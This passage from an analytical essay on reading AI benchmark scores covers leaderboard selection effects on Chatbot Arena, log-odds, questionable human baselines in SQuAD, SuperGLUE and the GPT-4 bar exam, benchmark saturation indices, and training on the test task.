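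OpenAI's access to the solutions was a good reason to worry about contamination, but neither Meyer nor Epoch reported evidence that OpenAI had trained o3 on them. The later score of 10% doesn't settle whether it did, because OpenAI also had the solutions to most of the problems in that test.

The released o3 solved 10% of such problems, so anyone who expected it to solve a quarter expected far too much. But its score was still at least five times that of the earlier models, so dismissing the advance would also have been a mistake. In Epoch's April results, o3 ranked above Grok-3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet but below two of OpenAI's smaller models.

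Other sceptics doubted the test itself, because FrontierMath marks only the final answer. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* objects that OpenAI's o3-mini scored 32% on it but did worse on proof-based contest problems than the essay's author had in ninth grade. This was a fair warning about o3-mini, but it was no reason to expect later models to struggle with proofs too, and GPT-5.6 Sol later proved the cycle double cover conjecture.

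Scores on FrontierMath have also risen a lot. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a second version after an audit found errors in 42% of the problems. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the main set and 88% on Tier 4, a harder set.

### Choosing the best of many versions

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that ranks models by votes instead of correct answers. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into ratings. If one model's rating is *d* points higher than another's, its expected share of the votes between them is

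1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

A lead of 17 points therefore corresponds to about 52% of the votes, and a lead of 100 points to 64%.

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, the version at the top of the Chatbot Arena leaderboard was not the one available to the public. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) later reported that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on Chatbot Arena in the month before the release, and that Google had tested ten between January and March. A company could try many versions, release the one that voters liked best and leave the other scores unpublished. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a competitor whose models had also been on the leaderboard.

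The highest of several noisy ratings tends to be too high, even if all the versions are equally good. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues submitted the same Cohere model twice under different names. One copy got 1,052 points and the other 1,069, with four other models between them on the leaderboard. Both ratings had a margin of error of about 20 points. If a company submitted 27 identical copies with 95% margins of that size, the highest rating would on average be a little over 20 points too high.

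They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models ranked between them. Part of that gap may be a real difference in quality.

LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. This is true but doesn't answer the objection, because noise lets a company gain by choosing the highest score.

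Their other arguments are stronger. Voters keep rating a model after its release, and the new votes gradually reduce the effect of early luck. LMArena calculated that a company that tested 50 versions would gain about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the advantage would then shrink towards zero. The operators also said that helping companies find their best version is good, and that any company could test versions privately under a policy published in March 2024. Singh and colleagues had found no private tests by academic labs and suspected that only some developers knew of the option.

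The largest estimates of the effect are the least reliable. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives the simulated gain as about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena objects that the result depends on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. A gain of 10 to 20 points is easier to defend. It would give a model only 51% to 53% of the votes against an equally good rival, but that can move it up several places.

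The timing still favours the developer, because journalists report a model's rank when the model is released, before many new votes have arrived. LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the model's score as "provisional" until the model had 2,000 new votes. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, Willison (2025) asked for a simpler remedy, a footnote stating how many versions the developer had tested and what the others scored.

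### Equal points, unequal gains

Even when two scores come from identical conditions, the difference in percentage points is a poor measure of how much a model has improved. On a test of 200 questions, a rise of 5 points always means ten more correct answers. But a rise from 50% to 55% only reduces errors from 100 to 90, while a rise from 90% to 95% halves them, from 20 to 10.

Log-odds account for this. The odds of a correct answer are the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones, *p*/(1 − *p*), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. At 90% accuracy the odds are 9 to 1, and at 95% they are 19 to 1.

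| Change in score | Errors out of 200 | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 55% | 100 to 90 | 0.20 |
| 90% to 95% | 20 to 10 | 0.75 |
| 98% to 99% | 4 to 2 | 0.70 |

A common model from educational testing connects log-odds to ability. It assumes that

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *θ* − *b*,

where *θ* is the ability of the person or system taking the test and *b* is the difficulty of the question. If all the questions are equally difficult, a gain of 0.75 in log-odds is a gain of 0.75 in ability. By this measure, going from 90% to 95% is nearly four times as large an improvement as going from 50% to 55%. The Bradley–Terry model works in the same way, with an opponent's strength in place of a question's difficulty.

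The difference matters when a job has many steps. Suppose a job has 20 steps, each must succeed, and success on one step doesn't affect the others. A model that is right 90% of the time at each step will finish 12% of such jobs. At 95% it will finish 36%. At 50% or 55% it will almost never finish one.

Log-odds have weaknesses too. Real tests mix easy and hard questions, and some official answers are wrong, as in HLE. Near the top of the scale, a few questions can also change the log-odds a lot. Astra led Sol by fewer than three questions on GPQA Diamond, but that is a difference of 0.31 in log-odds, more than the difference between scores of 50% and 55%.

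### Ranks and levels

Readers can use a score to rank systems ("Astra did better than Sol") or to judge how much one system can do ("Astra can solve 62.7% of unfamiliar problems"). Changing the harness on ARC-AGI-3 changed Astra's score, but Astra still scored higher than Sol.

In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt argues that benchmarks have mostly been good at ranking models. He accepts the usual complaints, including that researchers tune their models to the tests and that results don't carry over to the real world. But he reasons that benchmarks must have worked in some sense, because machine learning advanced mainly through competition on them.

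Hardt's evidence comes largely from image recognition. The ranking of popular models on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, mostly agrees with their ranking on the much larger ImageNet. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset of messy web images that they made as different from ImageNet as they could, except in size. When they trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. But the accuracy figures did not carry over between datasets, even similar ones.

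Benchmarks can help researchers find better methods even when the scores themselves are unreliable. Someone who used ImageNet in the 2010s to choose between two designs would usually have chosen well, even though the percentage was a poor guide to accuracy on other pictures. FrontierMath provides some newer evidence. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board after Epoch corrected the benchmark's problems, but the ranking of the models stayed similar.

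Hardt doubts that rankings of language models are generally as reliable as the older rankings. In the ImageNot experiment, every design learned from the same data. Language models learn from different collections of text, so a weaker model may score higher because it has seen more material like the test. Hardt proposes giving every model the same training on the task before testing it. Private testing also distorts the rankings on Chatbot Arena.

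When an index averages models' ranks across tasks, adding new models can reverse the order of existing ones even if their scores stay the same. Suppose an index covers three tasks. Model A comes first on two and second on the third, while model B comes second on two and first on the third. A leads with an average rank of 1.33 against B's 1.67. Then two weak models join the index. They come last on the first two tasks but place between B and A on the third, which moves A down to fourth on that task. A's average rank is now 2, so B leads with its unchanged average of 1.67.

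Indexes that average scores instead of ranks avoid this problem, but their order still depends on which tests they include. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that Astra leads Epoch's general index with 166 points, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and Sol at 162. Fable 5.1 was ahead of Astra on the Artificial Analysis index and first on Epoch's separate index for software engineering.

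Hardt's defence also gives little support to claims about AGI, because a ranking can show that this year's models are better than last year's, but not how far the best model is from a fixed goal.

### How practitioners used scores in 2024

In September 2024, before the o3 announcement, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States who worked with AI about how they used benchmarks (*More than Marketing?*, 2024). Eight worked in research, eight on products and three in policy, and the group included a nurse and a venture capitalist.

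The people interviewed mostly used scores to compare models. Academics generally thought public benchmarks were good enough to show progress in research. People working on products or policy often found them inadequate for real decisions, because the test tasks differed too much from what they needed a model to do. Some built their own tests instead.

Scores were more useful for rejecting models than for choosing them, since a low score could stop a company from deploying a model but a high score didn't guarantee deployment. This makes sense when a test covers only part of a job, because a model that fails a necessary task can be ruled out without testing the rest. But a low score isn't enough to rule a model out if the test setup caused it, as it partly did when GPT-5.6 Sol was first tested on ARC-AGI-3.

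Hardy and colleagues found their participants through professional contacts, social media and recommendations from other participants, so the sample can't show how common these habits were. The interviews also took place before companies had models that could do long tasks on their own.

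## What it means to say that AI beats humans on a test

When a company announces that its AI has beaten people on a test, the result seems easier to understand than a bare percentage. Most readers have some idea of what a person who does well on a reading test or a law exam can do, and they apply it to the AI. The reasoning has three premises:

1. People who score X on this test can usually do Y.
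2. The system scored X.
3. The link between X and Y holds for the system as it does for people.

It follows that the system can probably do Y. Long experience with people supports the first premise, and anyone who has the questions can check the second. The conclusion depends mostly on the last premise, the transfer premise, which headlines leave out.

Someone who passes the bar exam, which American law graduates take to become lawyers, can usually tell a real court decision from an invented one. The exam doesn't need to test this ability because nearly everyone who takes the exam has it, but an AI system might pass without it.

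The further a claimed ability goes beyond what a test measures, the more the claim depends on the assumption that test performance transfers to it. If the claimed ability is practising law, most of the evidence comes from other things that are true of people who pass the test.

### Giving human tests to AI

In *Position*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) call on researchers to stop evaluating AI with human tests. They compare the practice to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but a zero wouldn't mean the robot had died. Psychologists calibrate each test on a particular population, and it can fail even on people outside that population. For example, the SAT, an American university entrance exam, would be a poor test of young children.

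Psychologists check for *measurement invariance* to find out whether a test works equally well for two groups. A test has this property if people with the same level of a trait are equally likely to give each answer, whichever group they belong to. In the latent factor model, this requires *λ*, which is how strongly an answer depends on the hidden trait, to be the same in both groups. If *λ* differs, the same answer is better evidence of the trait in one group than in the other.

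Sühr and colleagues apply this to a personality questionnaire item meant to measure open-mindedness, which asks people whether they are "inventive" and find "clever ways to do things". In a sample of 470 people, *λ* was 0.60, so on a standard scale the trait explained 36% (0.60²) of the variation in answers. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the questionnaire 100 times, *λ* was 0.25, and the trait explained only about 6%.

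This is weak evidence about exams. All 100 runs came from one model, so they differed mainly because of randomness in its answers, whereas the 470 people had different personalities. Personality questions also have no right answers. If a model solves an equation, the solution is correct whether or not the model has anything like a human trait.

The example shows that the transfer premise needs checking. Researchers could test whether models with higher exam scores also do better at the job, which wouldn't require finding a human trait in the model. Sühr and colleagues also extend Hardt's point that rankings are less reliable when models have learned from different data. People and language models learn from very different material, so a model that beats people on one test may lose to them on another.

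### Reading, January 2018

In January 2018, Fortune's *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* reported that a system from the Chinese company Alibaba had scored 82.44 on SQuAD, the Stanford question-answering test, against 82.304 for humans. Microsoft had scored 82.650. In Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba AI Model Tops Humans in Reading Comprehension*, Luo Si, Alibaba's chief scientist for language processing, said it was an honour to witness machines "surpass humans in reading comprehension".

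*SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) measured human performance using workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs. The workers lived in the United States or Canada and earned $9 an hour. They read paragraphs from Wikipedia and highlighted the shortest piece of text that answered each question, at a recommended pace of 24 seconds each. The researchers collected at least three answers to each question, counted the second as the human attempt and used the others as the answer key.

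A person could therefore lose a point by highlighting slightly different words from the other readers. Rajpurkar and colleagues found that most mismatches were of this kind, such as "monsoon trough" instead of "movement of the monsoon trough". The headlines used a scoring rule called exact match, which gives that answer zero. Another rule, F1, gives partial credit for shared words. Leaving out "the", both words of the short answer appear in the long one, so its precision is 1. They make up two of the long answer's four words, so its recall is 0.5. The score is

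F1 = 2 × 1 × 0.5/(1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.67.

The human F1 score was 91.22, and *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) dates the first higher AI score to September 2018, eight months after the headlines.

Alibaba's lead on exact match was also tiny, at 0.136 points. The test had 9,533 questions, so the lead amounts to about 13 of them. It is smaller than the standard error of each score, which is roughly 0.4 points. Fortune wrote that the system had answered more than 100,000 questions, but most of those were training material.

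Other groups of people got very different scores. *NewsQA* (2016) gives a human F1 score of 80.7 on SQuAD, measured by another method. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) averaged 95.1 when they took the test themselves, after practising on 500 questions and checking their answers. AI had probably beaten the lower human score by mid-2017, when the best system scored 84.7, but the best system in 2020, XLNet, had only matched the higher one.

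That tie made it possible to test the transfer premise directly. Miller and colleagues wrote new questions in the same way about other kinds of text, and gave them to the same people and to more than 100 systems. On Amazon product reviews, the people scored 92.1 and XLNet scored 81.7. The systems' scores fell by an average of 17.4 points on the reviews and 14.0 on Reddit posts, while the people's fell by about 3 points on each. A SQuAD score of 95.1 was good evidence that a person could read product reviews accurately, but much weaker evidence that XLNet could.

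Jia and Liang (2017) found signs of this problem six months before the headlines. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, they added a misleading sentence to the end of SQuAD paragraphs. For a question about which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, they added a sentence about a quarterback called Jeff Dean in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", and a system that had answered correctly now chose Jeff Dean. With one randomly chosen sentence of this type, the average F1 score of 16 systems fell from 75 to 47, while people's fell from 92.6 to 89.2. Jia and Liang did not test Alibaba's system, but their results were a good reason to doubt that a SQuAD score meant the same for machines as for people.

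Miller and colleagues found that systems with higher SQuAD scores still generally did better on the new texts, and that scores barely fell on new questions about Wikipedia. The systems had become good at finding answers in encyclopedia paragraphs, which is a real skill but a much narrower one than reading.

### "Basic tasks", 2024

In April 2024 *Nature* ran the headline "AI now beats humans at basic tasks". The article was about Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024*, which compared AI with people on nine tasks, using one benchmark for each. The report's chart sets the human score on every benchmark at 100%, which makes nine different groups of people look like a single standard.

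The report was more cautious than the headline. It said that AI had passed people on several benchmarks but still trailed them in competition mathematics, planning and common-sense reasoning about images. It also said that AI beat people at basic reading comprehension in 2017, although newspapers had announced this in January 2018 and the report's 2021 edition had dated it to September 2018.

The human scores on SuperGLUE, the chart's benchmark for English, were collected in different ways, as Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) describe in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* For six of its ten tasks, SuperGLUE's makers hired online workers at an average of $23.75 an hour, trained them on up to 30 examples and kept those who did at least as well as the median worker. Five people then answered each question, and the majority answer counted as the human answer.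 For another task, which used news articles, the workers earned $3.60 an hour.

On most of the tasks, people answered only a small part of the test. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, they answered 100 items, about 3% of the total, and scored 89.0%, with a standard error of 3.1 points. The best system that Declerck and colleagues list for BoolQ scored 92.4%, so its lead could easily be chance.

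Melanie Mitchell replied to the *Nature* headline "AI now beats humans at basic tasks" with an essay whose title repeats it and adds "Really?" She gave four reasons why a win on a benchmark can mislead. The system may have seen the test questions in training (contamination), or it may have learned from very similar ones. It may rely on shortcuts, as a skin-cancer classifier did when it used the rulers in photographs of malignant tumours. Finally, its score may not predict real-world performance "in the same way it does for humans", which is an objection to the transfer premise.

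Mitchell's reasons explain why the headline did not follow from the scores, but they don't show how often each problem affected the nine results. Declerck and colleagues conclude that there was no real evidence that language models were superhuman, and that the same flawed comparisons could not show that people were still better.

### The bar exam, 2023

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it said the model had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers. *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam*, from Illinois Tech, the university of one of the researchers who ran the simulation, also put the score in the 90th percentile. GPT-4 scored about 298 out of 400. Half of the exam's marks come from 200 multiple-choice questions and half from written work.

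The bar exam's administrators do not publish percentiles. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found that GPT-4's reported rank near the 90th percentile matches a chart from a February exam in Illinois. Most people who take the exam in February failed it in July, and they score much lower than first-time candidates. Martínez also calculated where the same score would rank among other groups.

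| People compared with GPT-4 | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written work |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th percentile | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The last two rows are estimates that assume scores follow a bell curve. The final row is calculated from the one above it. About 31% of first-time candidates score below 270, the most common pass mark, and 62% score below GPT-4. So among the 69% who pass, (62 − 31)/69, or 45%, score below GPT-4. Martínez's abstract gives 48%, which is the result for a score of 300.

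The score itself was partly reliable. When Martínez repeated the multiple-choice section, GPT-4 got 75.6% right, almost the same as the original 75.7%. Changing the prompt affected the score more. GPT-4 got 70.9% with a minimal instruction and 79.5% with worked examples, which correspond to the 64th and 87th percentiles of first-time candidates.

The marks for written work are less certain. The original researchers graded the essays themselves, without the official marking guide or the training official graders receive. They compared GPT-4's answers with good answers from Maryland that had no published marks. At first they knew which essays GPT-4 had written, but they later asked other lawyers to grade the essays blind. The original researchers reject Martínez's conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*.

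People who passed the bar exam are the right group for comparing GPT-4 with lawyers, and GPT-4 scored near the middle of that group. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, ranked at or below the 2nd percentile against every group in Martínez's analysis. Someone who dismissed GPT-4's result because the 90th percentile figure was wrong would have missed a very large improvement.

None of these percentiles measures whether GPT-4 could work as a lawyer. Martínez points out that the exam covers general law rather than any one state's law, and that lawyers' daily work does not consist of answering multiple-choice questions. Candidates also take the exam without books, whereas GPT-4 had learned from an enormous collection of text.

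### How human baselines go wrong

In all three cases, the result depended on which people represented humans. In chess, IBM's Deep Blue played the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Declerck and colleagues contrast this with language tests, where "human" often meant whoever took an online job. One SuperGLUE task asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, but none of the people whose answers set the human score was a dictionary specialist.

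Low pay and lack of practice can make human scores too low. Declerck and colleagues suggest that the $3.60 wage may explain part of AI's lead on the news task. In Miller and colleagues' experiment, practised readers scored about 4 points higher on SQuAD than online workers did. Those readers were also researchers with a strong interest in the result, so practice may not explain the whole difference.

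Errors in the answer key can also favour machines. One BoolQ question asks whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel. The accompanying passage says that shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the official answer is "true". A careful reader who answers "false" is marked wrong, while a system trained on answers from the same source may learn to repeat its mistakes.

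Other choices make the human score higher than a typical person's. If five people each get 80% of the questions right and make their mistakes independently, their majority vote will be right 94% of the time. A system that scores 90% would beat each of them but lose to the group. A more accurate human baseline can therefore make AI look better or worse.

Time limits and equipment can also change the winner. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave people 960 questions about images under several conditions. People who saw each image for 80 milliseconds and only then read the question got 66.9% right. Those who read the question first and looked for as long as they liked got 81.0%. Of 20 AI models, 13 beat the first score and six beat the second. Even the untimed score may underestimate people, because they could not zoom in, and many of the questions that they missed and the models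 answered were about small details in large images.

Kang and colleagues also checked 101 reports that introduced image-question benchmarks. Of these, 52 gave no human score, another 28 gave one without the number of people tested, and only one stated a time limit. Without these details, readers can't tell what "human level" meant, though the omissions don't prove that the original studies were careless. On V*, a test of finding details in pictures, the published human score was 98.95%. People in Kang and colleagues' best condition got 60.6% on a sample of its questions, where guessing between the two options would have given 50%.

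Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reports on AI tests in chemistry and biology, developers should state how many people took part in the human baseline, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them and what resources they could use. If there is no baseline, they should explain why.

### What AI went on to do

In mathematics, people who dismissed comparisons with humans were wrong about where AI was going. Stanford HAI still placed AI behind people on competition problems in 2024, but by July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture. Judging that achievement doesn't require the transfer premise, because a proof's correctness doesn't depend on who wrote it. Strong contest results came before research ability in AI, as they often do in people, but they couldn't show how long it would take to get from one to the other.

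The reading headlines were wrong about the systems of 2018, which could only copy an answer out of a paragraph, but they were a better guide to where the field was heading. Luo Si told Fortune that the technology could gradually spread to customer service and patients' medical questions, and chatbots now handle both. Those chatbots run on later models that can write their own answers, so their success does not show that Alibaba's system could read better than a person.

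Kang and colleagues found that six models, including Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, beat people with unlimited viewing time on image tasks. But Kelly and colleagues found that leading models still make mistakes on some prompts that people find easy. A person who could answer the hardest image questions would rarely fail the easy ones, so a reader who assumes the same of these models will overestimate how dependable they are.

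The bar exam was a poor guide to at least one part of legal work. In 2025 a federal judge in Wyoming sanctioned three lawyers who had cited court cases that an AI system had made up. Lawyers were already using AI for court filings, and it could fail at something the exam's designers had little reason to test in people. Sühr and colleagues use the incident to warn that exam results encourage misplaced trust, though they give no evidence that the lawyers had relied on GPT-4's score. We also can't tell from this incident how often the models of late 2026 invent cases.

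## Why benchmarks are used up once developers work on them

By late 2025, the best models had almost no room left to improve on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) lists the top five scores, which range from 98.2% to 99.2%, a difference of five questions. MATH-500 is *saturated*, meaning that the best models score near the maximum and can no longer be distinguished by their scores.

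A common explanation for benchmark saturation is that companies work to raise their scores on well-known benchmarks, so the scores rise faster than the ability they are meant to measure. There is good evidence for this, but saturation has other possible causes. Models may have improved in general, or they may have seen the answers. Test makers may have chosen tasks that were only slightly too hard for the models of the day. Flawed questions can also stop scores from rising, leaving the best models with similar scores well below 100%.

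### Saturation, stagnation and human level

Akhtar and colleagues call a test saturated when the best models' scores are statistically alike and close to the highest score the test allows. A test that meets only the first condition has *stagnated*, and a better model could still pull ahead on it because there is room to score higher. On LiveBench, for example, which gets new questions regularly, the top five models scored about 79%, within 1.1 points of each other.

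Neither condition depends on how well people do on the test. Human baselines are often missing or inconsistent, and a test can remain useful after AI beats the human score. AI beat the human exact-match score on SQuAD in January 2018, but the test still separated better systems from worse ones as scores kept rising.

*The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) uses a simpler definition, counting a benchmark as saturated once a model scores 80%. By August 2025, models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google had passed that mark on 27 of the study's 52 benchmarks. The rule is easy to apply, but it does not measure whether a test can separate models. A test with 10,000 questions would count as saturated at 81% even if the leading models' scores were far apart, and LiveBench would not count as saturated at 79%.

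### An index of saturation

To measure saturation, Akhtar and colleagues compare the best score on a benchmark, *s*₁, with the fifth-best, *s*₅. They divide the gap by its standard error and turn the result into an index between 0 and 1:

*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅)/SE

*S* = exp(−*R*²)

If the two scores are equal, *R* is 0 and *S* is 1. A gap of one standard error gives an *S* of 0.37, and a gap of two gives 0.02. An *S* of at least 0.7 counts as "high" saturation, and at least 0.9 as "very high".

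The standard error comes from the usual formula for right-or-wrong questions, with one change. In place of the number of questions, *n*, the formula has its square root:

SE = √(*s*₁(1 − *s*₁)/√*n* + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)/√*n*)

The study makes this change because its benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand. With the true *n*, the largest tests would have tiny standard errors and would hardly ever count as saturated.

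Suppose a test has 10,000 questions, the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best scores 93%. The square root of 10,000 is 100, so

SE = √(0.95 × 0.05/100 + 0.93 × 0.07/100) ≈ 0.0336.

The gap of 0.02 is then 0.596 standard errors, and *S* = exp(−0.596²) ≈ 0.70, which barely counts as "high". If the formula used all 10,000 questions, the standard error would be a tenth as large. The same gap would be about six standard errors, far too large to be due to chance, and *S* would be almost zero.

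A test can therefore count as highly saturated on the index even when it clearly separates the first model from the fifth. The index mainly measures how close together the top scores are, with a mild adjustment for test size. On any test with more than about 116 questions, the first and fifth models can differ significantly at the 95% level while *S* is still above 0.7.

Going back to the true *n* would cause the opposite problem. Even if five models are equally good, luck spreads out their scores. If luck affects each model independently, the highest score will on average be about 1.65 standard errors above the lowest. That gives an *S* of about 0.07, which counts as "low" saturation even though the models are equally good.

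Akhtar and colleagues checked the effect of this choice by using the true test size instead. The benchmarks stayed in much the same order (rank correlation 0.92), but only 18.3% kept the same label. The index is therefore reasonable for comparing two benchmarks but unreliable for counting how many are saturated.

The index also can't distinguish saturation from stagnation. A test's true ceiling is usually unknown, so the index uses the best score so far instead, and the top models are always close to that. LiveBench has an *S* of 0.99, higher than MATH-500's 0.92, although models still get about a fifth of LiveBench wrong.

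### How many benchmarks are saturated

Akhtar and colleagues began with the 190 benchmarks mentioned in 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept text-only tests that had clear scoring rules and usable leaderboards and, generally, appeared in at least five reports. They then added others to cover more languages and formats. Of the final 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation. The total of 29 depends heavily on the square root in the formula.

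The paper's abstract states that saturation becomes more common as benchmarks age, but the trend is weak and not statistically significant. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. The rate among the newer benchmarks is more striking than the difference, because it suggests that many popular tests lose much of their value within two years.

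Keeping the test questions private made no detectable difference to saturation. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to show that secrecy doesn't help. If two of the four were saturated, for example, the 95% interval for the true saturation rate among private benchmarks would run from about 7% to 93%.

The study offers some evidence against the idea that benchmarks saturate because they get attention. Benchmarks with more citations were more saturated, but they were also older. After controlling for age, the correlation between citations and saturation was 0.22 and not significant (*p* = 0.12). The correlation between saturation and appearances in companies' reports was only 0.05.

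These results don't rule out that developers' effort affects saturation. With 60 benchmarks, a measured correlation of 0.22 is compatible with anything from no link to a moderate one. Most of the tests were included because developers used them often, so the sample has few neglected tests for comparison. Citations are also a crude measure of effort. If one developer trains hard for a test and its rivals don't, its model could pull ahead, which would widen the gap between the top models and make the test look less saturated.

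Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the formula for *S* includes the number of questions and gives a larger test a lower *S* for the same scores. Tests written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. The paper gives ARC-AGI as an example, but GPT-6 Astra has since scored 99.9% on the newest version.

Flat benchmark scores can later rise. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, collected results for 3,765 benchmarks in language and computer vision. Only about half had results from three or more dates. Among those with enough data, they sorted 1,079 curves of record scores by shape. Of these, 460 rose steadily, 378 rose early and then levelled off, and 241 stayed flat for a while before a sudden jump.

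Ott and colleagues point out that a curve can level off because the technology has stopped improving, because researchers have lost interest or because scores have reached the test's ceiling. The shape of the curve doesn't show which reason applies. The 241 late jumps show that a long period without progress doesn't prove a task is beyond AI.

### Training for the test

*Targeted effort* is work developers do to raise the score on a particular benchmark or kind of task. It isn't necessarily cheating, since a developer who finds that a model is bad at multiple-choice questions can train it on thousands of them without using any from the test.

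By late 2023 developers were describing such methods openly. The makers of Qwen, Olmo 1.7 and MAP Neo added example instructions and answers to the main stage of training. StableLM 2's makers rewrote some of their training data to look more like question-answering tasks. Google and Meta chose the data mixtures for Gemma and Llama 3 by testing how different mixtures affected benchmark scores.

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) compares 56 models from before and after November 2023 to measure how much such practices matter. Among models trained with the same amount of computing power, the newer ones scored on average 7 points higher on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, and 19 points higher on GSM8K, the set of grade-school word problems.

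They then gave every model the same extra training before testing it again. For MMLU, this was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 mathematics problems. Afterwards, the newer models no longer had a significant lead. The researchers also produced a similar lead by giving the extra training to only some of the older models.

Leaked answers probably don't explain why newer models do better on MMLU. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested models on two other benchmarks, ARC Challenge (a school science test unrelated to ARC-AGI) and HellaSwag. Testers normally score these by checking which answer a model rates as the most likely continuation of the text. Newer models had no lead when scored this way, but they moved ahead when the researchers turned the same items into multiple-choice questions like MMLU's. Memorised answers should have helped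 in both formats, so the likelier explanation is that newer models had become better at multiple-choice questions.

The GSM8K result is harder to interpret, because a model that practises on 600,000 mathematics problems may learn mathematics and also get used to the format. If so, the extra training gave the older models a real skill that the newer ones already had.

Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, gave models much less to learn from. They trained each model on one question with a known answer, and then on the benchmark's own questions without the answers. The model tried each question many times and was rewarded for matching its own most common answer.

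The main experiment used versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that various teams had trained further to improve reasoning. As released, these versions beat the original by an average of 27 points on mathematics tests. After Wang and Heckel gave all the models the same preparation, the lead almost disappeared. This suggests that the original could already do most of the mathematics but had little familiarity with the task. One exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a stronger model's answers and kept a consistent lead. The experiments used small models, so they can't show how much familiarity contributes to the scores of the leading systems.

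A model that is unfamiliar with a test's format can also score below its ability. Wang and Heckel found that base models (models that have had only the first, general stage of training) initially scored low on a test of medical diagnosis, but reached an accuracy comparable to doctors' after the same kind of preparation. A new benchmark may therefore look harder than it is, and some of the quick rise in scores after its release may come from models getting used to the format.

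Targeted effort produces real gains on the targeted task. If a customer needs a model that solves grade-school word problems, it doesn't matter that the developer trained it specifically to do so. Readers are mistaken when they take the higher score as evidence of a broader ability, such as general reasoning.

### Better models use up tests without special effort

General improvement would saturate a fixed test even if no developer had ever heard of it. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, describe this with a simple model of how useful a question is for comparing the best systems:

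usefulness = *φ*(*b* − *c*) × (1 − *z*)

Here *b* is the question's difficulty, *c* is the ability of the best systems, and *z* is the extent, from 0 to 1, to which training on the question or similar ones has revealed the answer. The function *φ* is largest when difficulty and ability are equal. A question that is much too easy or much too hard doesn't help in choosing between the leading systems, because they all get it right or all get it wrong. As *c* rises, more of the questions on a fixed test become too easy.

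The log-odds formula from educational testing shows how large this effect can be. Suppose one model is half a unit better than another on the log-odds scale. If the weaker model gets 50% of a set of questions right, the stronger one gets 62%. If both then improve by four units, they score 98.2% and 98.9% on the same questions. The difference in ability hasn't changed, but the lead has shrunk from 12 percentage points to 0.7. On a test of 200 questions, that is a drop from about 25 questions to one or two.

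Esposito and Zhang derive their result from assumptions rather than test data. Their model shows that general improvement is enough to use up a benchmark, but it can't show how often this has been the main cause.

There is some evidence that benchmark scores have risen partly for reasons other than preparation for the tests. In the experiment by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, models trained with more computing power still scored higher after every model had received the same preparation, so unequal preparation can't explain that part of the rise. It does explain the advantage of newer models over older ones trained with the same computing power, but leading developers have also greatly increased the computing power they use.

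### What it means when scores rise together

If general improvement drives scores, models should improve on many tests at once, including tests with little in common. Deveci and Ataman sorted their 52 benchmarks into seven types, such as mathematics, programming and reading comprehension. Newer models scored higher on most benchmarks in most types. Within each type, a model that improved on one benchmark generally improved on the others.

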